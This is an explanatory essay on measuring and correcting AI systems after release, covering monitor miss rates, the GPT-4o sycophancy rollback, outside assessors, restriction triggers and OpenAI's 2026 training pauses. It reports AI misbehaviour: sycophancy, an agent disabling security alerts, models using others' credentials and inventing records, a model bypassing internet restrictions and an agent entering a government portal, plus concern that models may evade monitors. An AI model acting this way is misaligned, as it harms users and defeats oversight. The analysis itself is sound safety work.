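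Replaying conversations gives a developer more evidence without exposing more users, but sample size is still a problem. The real-use check of GPT-5.4 covered about 700,000 conversations. If the audit found nothing new, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 4 in a million for any one new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers claimed a looser bound of 29 in a million because they assumed that the audit reliably notices a new kind of misbehaviour only after ten examples, and they allowed for as many as ten new kinds at once. On the same assumptions, the coding agent's partners would need about 100 weeks, instead of 15, to rule out unknown failures at a rate of one in a million.

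OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the practical limit of its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. The agent's file-deletion fault occurs once in 200,000 sessions, so it would be at or near that limit. Old conversations also cannot show what people will try once a model has new abilities.

### What driverless cars can teach

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need to drive 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that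 distance.

A decade later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has come close to that distance. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles without a human driver up to the end of March 2026. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, its cars had 94% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries and 82% fewer that set off an airbag, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

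Waymo reports 47 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 50. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. Although a count of three is small, the 95% upper bound on the expected number of crashes is only about 8, or a sixth of the human figure, if the estimate for human drivers is accurate.

The evidence about deaths alone is much weaker. At the rate RAND used, human drivers would cause only about 2.4 deaths in 220 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would not meet the 95% standard. Waymo's cars also drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The results therefore do not apply to country roads, just as the partners' clean record does not apply to a different group of users.

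Waymo can show a clear improvement because it also counts non-fatal crashes, which happen more often. The coding agent's developer could likewise count the agent's attempts to delete files outside the project folder, which the operating system blocks. If the agent makes 100 such attempts for every file that a user permanently loses, the developer can measure the rate of attempts in a hundredth of the time it would take to measure the rate of losses. The developer would still have to check that attempts and losses rise and fall together, because an update could reduce the blocked attempts without making the agent safer inside the project folder.

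## Reading live behaviour

A developer can count only the faults that people or monitoring tools detect. If the coding agent deletes a folder that the user never asked it to touch, the deletion may appear in a log, a complaint or a staff tester's notes, or it may go unrecorded. Before interpreting a piece of evidence, the developer has to know how it was likely to be found.

### What each source can show

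Automated flags cover every session and can arrive within minutes, but a monitor detects only the kinds of behaviour it was built to detect. For example, a monitor for deletions outside the project will miss a disastrous deletion inside it. User reports can reveal faults nobody had thought of, but people report only harm they notice and mind. Someone who gets working malware from the agent has no reason to complain. Reports also undercount harm. If one in 20 users who lose a file reports it, five reports a week mean about 100 losses a week.

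Staff testers can notice a problem before anyone has a way to measure it, but there are few of them, and they know the product too well to use it as a beginner would.

An A/B test, which compares randomly assigned versions during a controlled rollout, gives the best evidence of what an update changed, but only for the outcomes the developer measures. If the developer measures only finished tasks and user ratings, an agent that finishes more tasks by deleting whatever blocks them could win the comparison.

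Reports of misuse and security flaws from victims, researchers and governments show that a harm is possible, but seldom how common it is. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how US government testers found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a released product. The testers first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, then found a way past those protections too. OpenAI learned what to fix, but not whether anyone had already used the flaws. Some outside testers also work with lowered safeguards to find out what a model can do (OpenAI, 2026), so their results don't describe its ordinary use.

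### Counts, missed cases and blocked actions

Suppose the coding agent's monitor raises 40 correct flags in a week with the partners and 400 in the first week with the public. The count has risen tenfold, but the number of sessions has risen a hundredfold, so the rate has fallen from 1 in 5,000 sessions to 1 in 50,000. This rate can still be misleading if most public users never let the agent delete anything, in which case the developer should divide by the sessions that contain a deletion. The developer should also note any change to the monitor, because a better monitor raises the count even when the agent behaves as before.

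Public debate often relies on incident counts without the number of agent runs behind them. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Readers can't tell from that figure alone how often OpenAI loses control of an agent, or whether the problem is getting worse. The count still matters for severe incidents, since even one break-in proves that containment can fail.

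Monitors also miss cases, and the developer can estimate how many by reading a random sample of unflagged sessions. The classifier for commands that users would regret spent a week in shadow mode and flagged 1,000 of the partners' 200,000 sessions, about 200 of them correctly. Suppose staff then read a random 2,000 of the other 199,000 sessions and find a real problem in four.

- The estimated number of missed problems is 4/2,000 × 199,000 ≈ 400.
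- The total number of real problems is therefore about 200 + 400 = 600.
- The classifier caught about 200 of the 600, or a third.

The staff found only four problems in the sample, so the estimate is imprecise. The 95% range runs from about 110 to 1,020 missed problems, which means the classifier may have caught anywhere from 16% to 65% of all problems. Even if the staff had found none, the rule of three would put the upper limit at about 300 misses, which corresponds to a catch rate as low as 40%.

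At five minutes a session, reading the sample takes about 170 hours. The developer can learn more from the same work by reading sessions where problems are likely. If nearly all the regretted commands are deletions, and only 10,000 of the unflagged sessions contain a deletion, a random 2,000 of those sessions should contain about 80 problems. The range then narrows to between 320 and 480 misses. Staff should still read a few hundred sessions without deletions in case the assumption is wrong. Reviewers also miss things, and for some deletions they can only find out whether the user regrets them by asking.

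A safeguard that blocks actions leaves a different gap in the evidence. Suppose the partners go 15 weeks without losing a file outside their project folders, because the operating system blocks every such deletion. The agent may never have tried to delete one, or it may have tried 500 times a week. The partners can find out which from a log of blocked attempts, but they can't tell from it whether the agent would have stopped after one file or emptied the disk. They learn even less when the model refuses a task, because it never starts. People who expect to be blocked may not try, so attempts could rise once the safeguard is gone. Similarly, a bank never learns which of the loan applicants it rejected would have repaid.

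The stronger a safeguard is, the weaker the evidence for removing it. The developer can recover some of that evidence by letting blocked actions run in a sandbox. If users can undo the harm, it can also replace the block with a warning in a random 1% of sessions. That would be 2,000 partner sessions a week, and a week without failures would still be consistent with a failure rate of 1 in 670. The developer can't responsibly run this experiment on the public for malware, so it has to use its own testers.

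OpenAI acknowledged in its December 2026 account of how it measures alignment that blocking safeguards "limit what we can learn about how models would act without them". The company values evidence from real use because real tasks cover far more situations than a fixed set of tests. While monitoring its own staff's use, for example, it found an agent that had turned off security alerts. The user had told the agent not to send Slack messages, and it had taken this to include the alerts.

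OpenAI lists several other weaknesses in this evidence. Users and tasks change, so successive models are hard to compare. Rare failures may take a long time to appear, monitors may miss them, and its researchers' work may not resemble other people's. OpenAI therefore combines live evidence with fixed tests and "auditor" agents, which repeatedly alter a task to try to make a model misbehave. The auditors have found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. This combination is sensible, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how many cases its monitors miss, and outsiders need that estimate to work out a failure rate from the number of flagged cases.

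### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a faulty update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, after favourable results from automated tests and live users. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering people, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

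OpenAI updates a model like GPT-4o by first training it on examples of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects what the model learns.

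The April update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user ratings give them 5 and 9. With 80% of the weight on the main signal, the honest answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. With 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.5 to 6.5, and training will favour flattery even though neither signal has changed.

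Before the release, the results of OpenAI's offline tests, which run on stored questions without live users, generally looked good. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could stop a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

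Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. OpenAI monitored early use, internal signals and user feedback over the following two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because switching faster could have caused new faults. The episode lasted about five days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and much shorter statement on the fault, put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at 500 million.

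A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because more users would have made OpenAI more certain of the wrong conclusion. The test used ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and patterns of use, and a flattering model can do well on all three. OpenAI had also used ratings to train the update, so good ratings in the test were partly a sign that the training had worked, and poor evidence that the model was good for people.

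In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) wrote that the company's biggest miss was giving automated tests and A/B results more weight than its testers' judgment. That is fair, though a company can't cancel every release that somebody finds slightly off. It can respond to a vague warning by running a specific test. For example, OpenAI could have delayed the release for a few days while testers compared the old and new models' replies to people who described reckless plans.

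OpenAI promised to change its release process in several ways:

- Problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality can now block a release, even when they are hard to measure and the A/B results look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Some updates will first go to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision.
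- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The first change matters most because it makes testers' impressions a formal part of the release decision. But OpenAI did not say how much unease among testers is enough to stop a release, so the next close decision will again depend on who makes it. The volunteers may help less than it seems, because people who sign up to test a chatbot are unlikely to resemble those who turn to it in distress.

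### What privacy keeps out of view

Somebody has to read what users wrote to check a flag or sample unflagged sessions, and many users have good reasons to prevent that. The coding agent's partners may be working on unreleased products or hospital records. When businesses build on its models, OpenAI by default keeps logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Approved customers can choose Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI does not keep their requests or the model's responses after processing them.

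Zero data retention makes it harder to catch a harmful task spread over several sessions, because the monitor needs to compare them. OpenAI's older checks for zero-retention customers examined each interaction separately. Anthropic responded to the same problem by requiring business users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic later planned to let companies store the data themselves.

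OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced an alternative called Private Safety Processing. The customer's content stays on the customer's own systems, or on OpenAI's systems under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated software looks for patterns across related interactions. When it finds a risk, OpenAI learns the risk's category and severity but not the content, and can use this to decide whether to act against the account. The customer gets the full alert and may share the content to explain or appeal. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that the scheme does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans.

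This lets OpenAI act on misuse that it could not have seen before, but it shows much less about how well the monitor works. OpenAI's staff can't read a flagged session to check the flag, so they learn about false positives mainly when customers appeal, and appeals don't reveal what the monitor missed. In a related scheme, OpenAI stores encrypted content itself and may keep flagged material and a sample of requests for automated review, which could find some of the missed cases. But a second model often misses the same cases as the first, as Yang found with paired judges.

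OpenAI also reserves the right to have people review flagged content from particular customers, after notifying those customers, if it needs to investigate a severe risk. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges of such systems.

Suppose partners who account for 80,000 of the coding agent's 200,000 weekly sessions choose zero retention. The developer can sample only the other 120,000, and if these partners include most of the banks and hospitals, the result may not apply to them. The developer could ask these partners to read a random sample of their own sessions and report only how many they read and how many contained a problem. That would work for accidental deletions, which the partners also want to find, but not for a customer who is misusing the agent.

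### What the outside assessors may see

Users and regulators depend on the developer to report all this evidence honestly. OpenAI named its four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026. thezvi quotes the terms at length.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it may see | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Selected models, training data, flagged behaviour and monitoring systems | OpenAI chooses which employees it may question |
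| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including cases the monitors missed | Versions of the model saved during that run, transcripts and monitoring records | The first phase covers only one run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests and past transcripts | It cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
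| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Most of this access covers training, tests and internal use, so the assessors will probably learn little about how the public uses the models. METR's task comes closest to reading a sample of unflagged sessions, because METR can search the run for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed.

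OpenAI keeps considerable control over what the assessors can see and publish. It may withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because the information is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and may request redactions. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full findings. Transluce will also publish which requests for access OpenAI refused, so readers will know what it could not examine.

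Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised assessors "employee-like access" in September. Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for these assessments and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. The critics have the stronger case on access to staff, because someone who worked on a monitor may know where it fails, and an assessor who cannot speak freely with that person may never look there.

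Even so, the terms allow more than some earlier reviews did. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it made no redactions. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days at OpenAI and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than their own. That detail comes from *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), published by Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI. In its report on the break-in, METR (2026) disclosed that it had edited the text in response to OpenAI's feedback and had not checked the claims in OpenAI's separate report.

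Longer access matters most when the number of flags falls. After examining GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) warned that if later models appeared to misbehave much less often, they might only have learned to evade the monitors, and that nobody could rule this out without deep access to internal systems. METR now has some of that access for a single training run, so it can test how much the monitors missed there. It would need the same access to later runs to tell whether a drop in flags meant better behaviour.

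## Tightening, loosening and withdrawing

When live behaviour reveals a problem, the developer has to decide how far to restrict the system and, later, when to lift the restriction. A weak response lets the harm continue, but a strong one takes a useful product away from people who did nothing wrong.

### The range of corrections

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is an early guide to limiting a model after its release. A developer can restrict particular users, cap usage, remove some of the model's abilities, forbid certain uses or shut the model down. A cap can apply to requests per hour or to the total number of users, and a shutdown can range from taking the model off the market to destroying it. The developer can also combine these measures, for example by removing a feature for the public but keeping it for outside auditors.

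Companies have both restricted and withdrawn models after release. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic replies, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because it made things up. Both were easier to withdraw than a model would be today, because few customers had time to build anything on them. In 2023 Microsoft kept its Bing chatbot running but limited the length of conversations. O'Brien and colleagues class session resets as a restriction on a model's abilities, since the model loses what came earlier in the conversation. They also cite Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who said that preparation had helped to reduce bureaucracy when the company repaired Bing after complaints.

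The coding agent's developer could prepare these changes for the public stage, from mildest to strongest:

| Change | Example of a trigger | Who decides | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the threshold at which a classifier flags a session | Sampling suggests that the classifier misses more than 10% of malware requests | The engineer on duty | More false positives |
| Fallback, which sends flagged requests to a less capable model | A new kind of harmful request appears that the classifier can't yet tell from ordinary work | The head of safety | Worse answers on that subject |
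| Narrower permissions | The agent damages one live database | The engineer on duty | Users do the blocked work by hand |
| Fewer users | Harm is concentrated among new users, and staff can't explain it within a day | The head of safety | People lose a tool that they had started to rely on |
| Rollback | The rate of a serious fault doubles after an update | The release manager | Users lose the update's improvements, including any security fixes |
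| Withdrawal | The agent causes serious, permanent harm that no milder change would stop | The chief executive, or the engineer on duty if no senior person answers within 30 minutes | Everyone's work stops, and customers' own products may break |

The developer shouldn't work through this list from the top. Mild changes are usually narrow, and a narrow change works only if staff know what caused the harm. If the agent is destroying databases and nobody knows why, the developer should first cut its write access for everyone, then restore access group by group as it finds the cause. If the problem is a wrongly worded warning, the developer can start with the smallest change that might work.

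Some customers can't safely lose the system at short notice. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that a developer and its safety-critical customers agree on a substitute in advance, such as an older model, conventional software or human staff. They also want contracts to permit sudden restrictions, so that a company doesn't restore a dangerous model to keep a promise of uninterrupted service.

### What a change to a classifier achieves

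Suppose the developer releases the coding agent publicly with its malware classifier on a stricter setting than the one described earlier. Of the 20 million weekly sessions, 200 are attempts to build malware. The classifier catches 95% of those attempts and flags 1% of harmless sessions.

- True flags: 0.95 × 200 = 190.
- False flags: 0.01 × 19,999,800 ≈ 200,000.

Only about one flag in 1,050 is correct. If the false positives fall at random, 18% of users have at least one harmless session flagged each week.

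Now suppose the developer retrains the classifier and cuts false positives by 85% without losing any detection. The share of users affected each week falls to 3%, but the classifier still flags 30,000 harmless sessions a week, and only about one flag in 160 is correct. Harmless sessions outnumber harmful ones by 100,000 to one, so even a very low error rate produces far more false flags than true ones. For half of the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless session in 105,000. A developer should therefore never ban someone because of a single flag from a classifier like this.

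Raising the threshold takes minutes, while retraining takes longer and needs new examples. The higher threshold described earlier gives 180 true flags and 20,000 false ones. Compared with the strict setting, it flags 180,000 fewer harmless sessions a week but lets ten more attempts through. Retraining flags 170,000 fewer harmless sessions and lets no more attempts through. A developer facing thousands of complaints will be tempted to raise the threshold because it is quicker, but whether that is the right choice depends on how much damage ten more attempts a week could do.

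Fallback to a less capable model reduces the time lost to each false positive, but not the number of false positives. If a user loses ten minutes to a refusal and two to a weaker answer, 200,000 false positives a week waste about 33,000 hours with refusals and 6,700 with fallback. Adding the retrained classifier reduces the loss to 1,000 hours. But fallback protects people only if the less capable model can't do the same harm.

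### Claude Fable 5 and the hidden safeguard

Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 started a dispute over whether users should know when a safeguard has acted. Fable 5 has the same underlying hacking ability as Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had kept from the public in April, so Anthropic gave Fable 5 unusually strict filters.

The complaints began with a passage in the model's system card, the document describing its tests and safeguards. Anthropic wrote that it would subtly lower the quality of answers to requests that seemed aimed at developing rival frontier language models, and that users would not be able to see this. According to Understanding AI, critics feared that the restriction would stop academics from measuring the model's performance or doing AI research in the public interest. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, called a model that becomes less intelligent without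 telling him "categorically misaligned". Late the next evening, Anthropic backed down and said it would openly hand such requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

The visible fallback was the better choice for both users and outside testers, although attackers can learn from a visible refusal which requests to change. When a safeguard is hidden, innocent users can't report false positives, and the developer needs those reports to correct it. If the coding agent silently wrote worse code in 30,000 harmless sessions a week, some users would put that code into their products and blame themselves when it failed. Outside testers would also be measuring a weaker model without knowing it.

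Anthropic corrected some false positives just as quickly, including the one on "What is protein?" But within days it took the whole model offline to comply with the government order that Alex Stamos criticised. Anthropic's own rules had not triggered that withdrawal. A developer that depends on a government's permission therefore also needs to know what evidence would make the government act or let the model return.

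### Why triggers should come before launch

A trigger is a condition that requires someone to change a safeguard. It needs a measure, a limit, an action, a deadline and a named person. For example, if staff confirm that the coding agent has permanently destroyed data in two unrelated projects within seven days, the engineer on duty has one hour to remove the agent's permission to delete anything.

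Before launch, staff can set limits without defending a particular result, because nobody knows which limit the system will break. After launch, the company has customers and revenue to lose, and staff can easily choose a limit that the current figures already meet. OpenAI, for example, had no written rule for acting on its testers' doubts about GPT-4o.

A written trigger can also set the burden of proof in advance. In August 2026, OpenAI described a rule for its research on advanced models. If monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An inconclusive investigation therefore leads to a pause, instead of the further discussion that would follow under many informal arrangements.

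Stopping a system needs less authority than restarting it. OpenAI's chain of advisory group, leadership and board works for a launch, which can wait a week, but an emergency stop can't wait for a meeting. O'Brien and colleagues describe a cord along Toyota's production line that any worker could pull to pause the line. They also imagine an AI system that starts to misbehave at one in the morning. An automatic limit cuts off most customers when 3% of answers are unsatisfactory, and the security team's leader later shuts down the whole model without waking the chief executive.

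Written triggers cover only the harms that someone has foreseen, so staff also need the power to act when no limit has been reached. Automatic triggers can also raise false alarms, which may interrupt a healthy service or teach staff to ignore alerts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low limit for gentle responses, such as filtering outputs, and a high one for a shutdown. This is sensible when the harm is reversible, but if it would be permanent, the developer has to set the shutdown limit lower and accept more false alarms.

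OpenAI has since proposed more automatic triggers. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported guidelines from late September under which developers would set limits that block further training and track whether models recognise when they are being tested. A high-priority alert would pause the affected run without waiting for a person. The guidelines cover only training by reinforcement learning, so they set no triggers for systems already in public use.

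### Why loosening needs more evidence

Suppose a rule against deletions costs the coding agent's users 1,000 hours a week. If the agent has a certain fault, removing the rule would cost them the equivalent of 100,000 hours a week in lost work. Let p be the probability that the fault exists. The expected loss without the rule is p × 100,000 hours, so the rule is worth its cost whenever

p > 1,000/100,000 = 1%.

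A single credible report could raise p from 0.5% to 2%, which is enough to justify introducing the rule. To remove it, the developer has to be more than 99% sure that the fault is absent. The developer therefore needs little evidence to tighten and a great deal to loosen. The reverse is true if the restriction does more damage than the fault would, as it might for a hospital that can't use the agent to defend its network.

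Loosening also takes longer because the evidence comes slowly. If the developer will accept one permanent loss in a million sessions, then by the rule of three it needs 3 million sessions without such a loss under the looser safeguard. A trial on a random 1% of public sessions would take 15 weeks to collect them, while one confirmed loss could end the trial in an afternoon.

Medicine has a similar arrangement. In COVID-19 vaccine trials, one participant's unexplained illness could pause a trial, and restarting it required an investigation, a recommendation from an independent safety board and the consent of regulators. O'Brien and colleagues note that AstraZeneca needed approval in Brazil, India, Japan, South Africa and Britain to continue one trial. They acknowledge that this was cumbersome, and delaying a vaccine can lead to deaths. Restricting software usually does much less harm, so a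 slow restart is easier to justify.

A gap between the limits for tightening and loosening also stops a safeguard from switching back and forth by chance. Suppose the agent makes an average of five attempts a week to delete files outside the project, and the number varies at random. If the developer tightens a rule whenever there are more than five attempts and loosens it whenever there are five or fewer, the rule will change in nearly half of all weeks, although the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. If the developer instead loosens the rule only after four consecutive weeks with two attempts or fewer, the chance of any given four weeks meeting that condition is about 1 in 4,000. The count has to include blocked attempts, or a tighter rule will lower it even when the agent tries just as often.

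Restrictions can accumulate under this approach. Users hampered by an unnecessary rule may leave without complaining, and when a safeguard blocks an action, the developer can't see the evidence that would justify removing the safeguard. The developer can set a review date for each new restriction and require someone to justify keeping it then. It should also loosen one rule at a time, for a small random group, so that it can tell what caused any increase in harm.

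### A safety case with a deadline

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how tests of safeguards could trigger a correction before risk becomes unacceptable. In its hypothetical example, a developer offers an assistant that could help a novice (someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) cause large-scale harm. The developer has to show that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds no more than a threshold T to the expected harm.

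Experts write harmful requests that represent the work an attacker would need to do. A paid red team then works through the requests, trying to defeat the safeguards. The developer records how long each tester takes to get useful answers. It tests account bans separately and adds the time a banned attacker would lose opening a new account.

The next step converts this effort into risk. Let a be the number of attempts a year, D the damage from a successful attempt, f(t) the distribution of the time people are willing to spend, and p(t) the probability of success after time t. The expected annual harm is

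R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The developer calculates R with the safeguarded assistant and without any assistant. The difference is the uplift, meaning the risk that the assistant adds. Safeguards reduce it by making each request take longer. If an attacker makes Q requests a day with an unrestricted assistant, and needs E(r) extra days to get r requests past the safeguards, then

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unrestricted(r/Q).

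In words, the attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later, and fewer people are willing to work for that long.

For example, suppose ten people a year make an attempt, each success causes $100 million in damage, and an attacker who completes 40 requests has a 10% chance of success. An unrestricted assistant answers two requests a day, so the work takes 20 days. The safeguards add one day per request, or 40 days in all. Without an assistant, the same work takes 90 days.

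| Situation | Time needed | Share of people willing to spend it | Expected annual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 90 days | 1% | $1 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 60 days | 5% | $5 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 20 days | 50% | $50 million |

With safeguards, the uplift is $4 million a year. If T is $10 million, the developer may deploy the assistant. If the safeguards fail completely, the uplift rises to $49 million.

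The red team therefore keeps working after release and watches for methods that other people discover. If the developer forecasts that risk will exceed T, it has to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before that happens. Clymer and colleagues allow one month for this and admit that the figure is arbitrary. To check it, they simulated many deployments in which all the safeguards suddenly stopped working. With their example figures, risk took three months to cross the threshold, two months longer than the allowed response time, because novices needed time to complete an attempt.

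The invented example above would fail this check because a month would be too slow. Once its safeguards stopped working, a new attacker would need only 20 days, and someone already partway through could finish sooner. Clymer and colleagues leave harms this fast as an open problem. They suggest that developers practise emergency responses before release, which would at least show whether a promised deadline is realistic.

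The other inputs are also uncertain. Experts have to estimate how many people will try and how long they will persist, and the researchers call their calculation a toy model. The simulation assumes that a newly discovered weakness doesn't change the number of attempts, but publicity might attract more attackers and shorten the three months. The case covers only novices, so it offers no assurance about a well-funded criminal group. It is mainly useful for comparing the time a developer needs with the time an attacker needs, which a developer can do even with rough figures.

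### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI restricted its own models several times in 2026, mostly before the public had access to them. The first case it described in detail was a model for long-running tasks, which it withdrew from internal use. OpenAI explained that persistence helps such a model solve hard problems but also gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Even after adding new tests and monitoring, the company restored only limited access, which was cautious because tests built from known failures can't rule out others.

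The break-in at Hugging Face in July led to a wider pause. According to OpenAI's August account, the company immediately stopped advanced models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon began loosening these limits in small steps, first restoring a more restricted way to run code, then examining each research job separately before letting it resume. Safety and alignment work moved to the new, more secure systems first, which let OpenAI continue the research most likely to help with the underlying problem.

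In August, OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called it the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face break-in. The Preparedness Framework's existing rule for Critical capability also applied to Astra, which was not involved in the break-in, but OpenAI followed the rule only in part, letting some work on Astra continue.

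The September halt involved a model that was supposed to identify a person from clues in a blog post by searching a stored copy of the web. When the search tool returned nothing useful, the model reached a public chatbot on the live internet. Monitoring raised an alert, but the run didn't stop automatically as it should have. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's admission that this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours later. The 30-minute rule was already a month old, so the main problem was staff's uncertainty about what to do when the automatic stop failed.

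OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped them from using tools. India.com's *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) quotes two conditions for ending the halt. OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and carry out further attacks on its own system. It had previously approved the training on the assumptions that the model couldn't reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The incident disproved the first assumption. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that a later review cast doubt on the second. The review found other cases of outside contact that monitoring had rated less severely than expected. Reviewers had misread some alerts because the model failed to get the information it was looking for, and they assumed it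 hadn't reached the outside service.

The further attacks justified stopping all the affected work instead of repairing one fault. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that OpenAI had kept a few connections open for purposes such as logging, and that its testing agents found weaknesses in almost every one. Fixing only the gap from 20 September would have left the others open. OpenAI also added two independent blocks, either of which should be enough to prevent the same kind of access.

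Training resumed after 11 days under tighter rules. According to cash.ch's *Nach Hacks*, OpenAI's most advanced models now learn to search for information in an "offline world" of stored web content. OpenAI also decided not to continue training the model involved, even though its training had correctly penalised the behaviour. It planned a new run with more work on alignment, which seems wise because a model may still tend to look for gaps after one is closed.

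### Feedback delay and time to harm

Feedback delay is the time from a harmful behaviour to a working correction, including the time to notice the behaviour, understand it, decide what to do and act. In September, OpenAI needed about 18 minutes to notice the problem and begin a review, and more than two hours to stop it, so better monitoring would have saved very little time. OpenAI has since introduced a central stop system that deals with the slower part, but a person still has to order the stop.

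In another case, detection took far longer. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking for information about public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal and opened both public and private files. Australian officials said it had not accessed any personal data. According to Mediafax, OpenAI discovered the incident on 11 August, 54 days later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, 30 days after that. The second delay matters because the owner of a system can't repair it or check for damage until someone reports the problem.

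The coding agent's file-deletion fault occurs about 100 times a week among the public. These are the numbers of cases that would occur during delays of different lengths:

| Delay | Comparable case | Deletions in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | OpenAI's central stop system, after an order | Fewer than 0.01 |
| 2.5 hours | Stopping the September run | 1.5 |
| 5 days | Correcting the GPT-4o update | 71 |
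| 54 days | Discovering the Australian incident | 770 |

A shorter delay means fewer later cases, but the first user still depends on the 30-day copies and the block on deletions outside the project.

The developer should therefore compare the delay with the time to harm, which is how long a behaviour takes to do serious damage. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident, the alert came more than 30 hours before the break-in, which would have left people plenty of time to act. In 2012, faulty trading software cost Knight Capital $440 million in less than an hour. O'Brien and colleagues point out that stock exchanges and nuclear plants handle fast failures with automatic shutdowns. If harm takes minutes and the response takes hours, a developer needs either an automatic stop or a prior limit on what the system can do.

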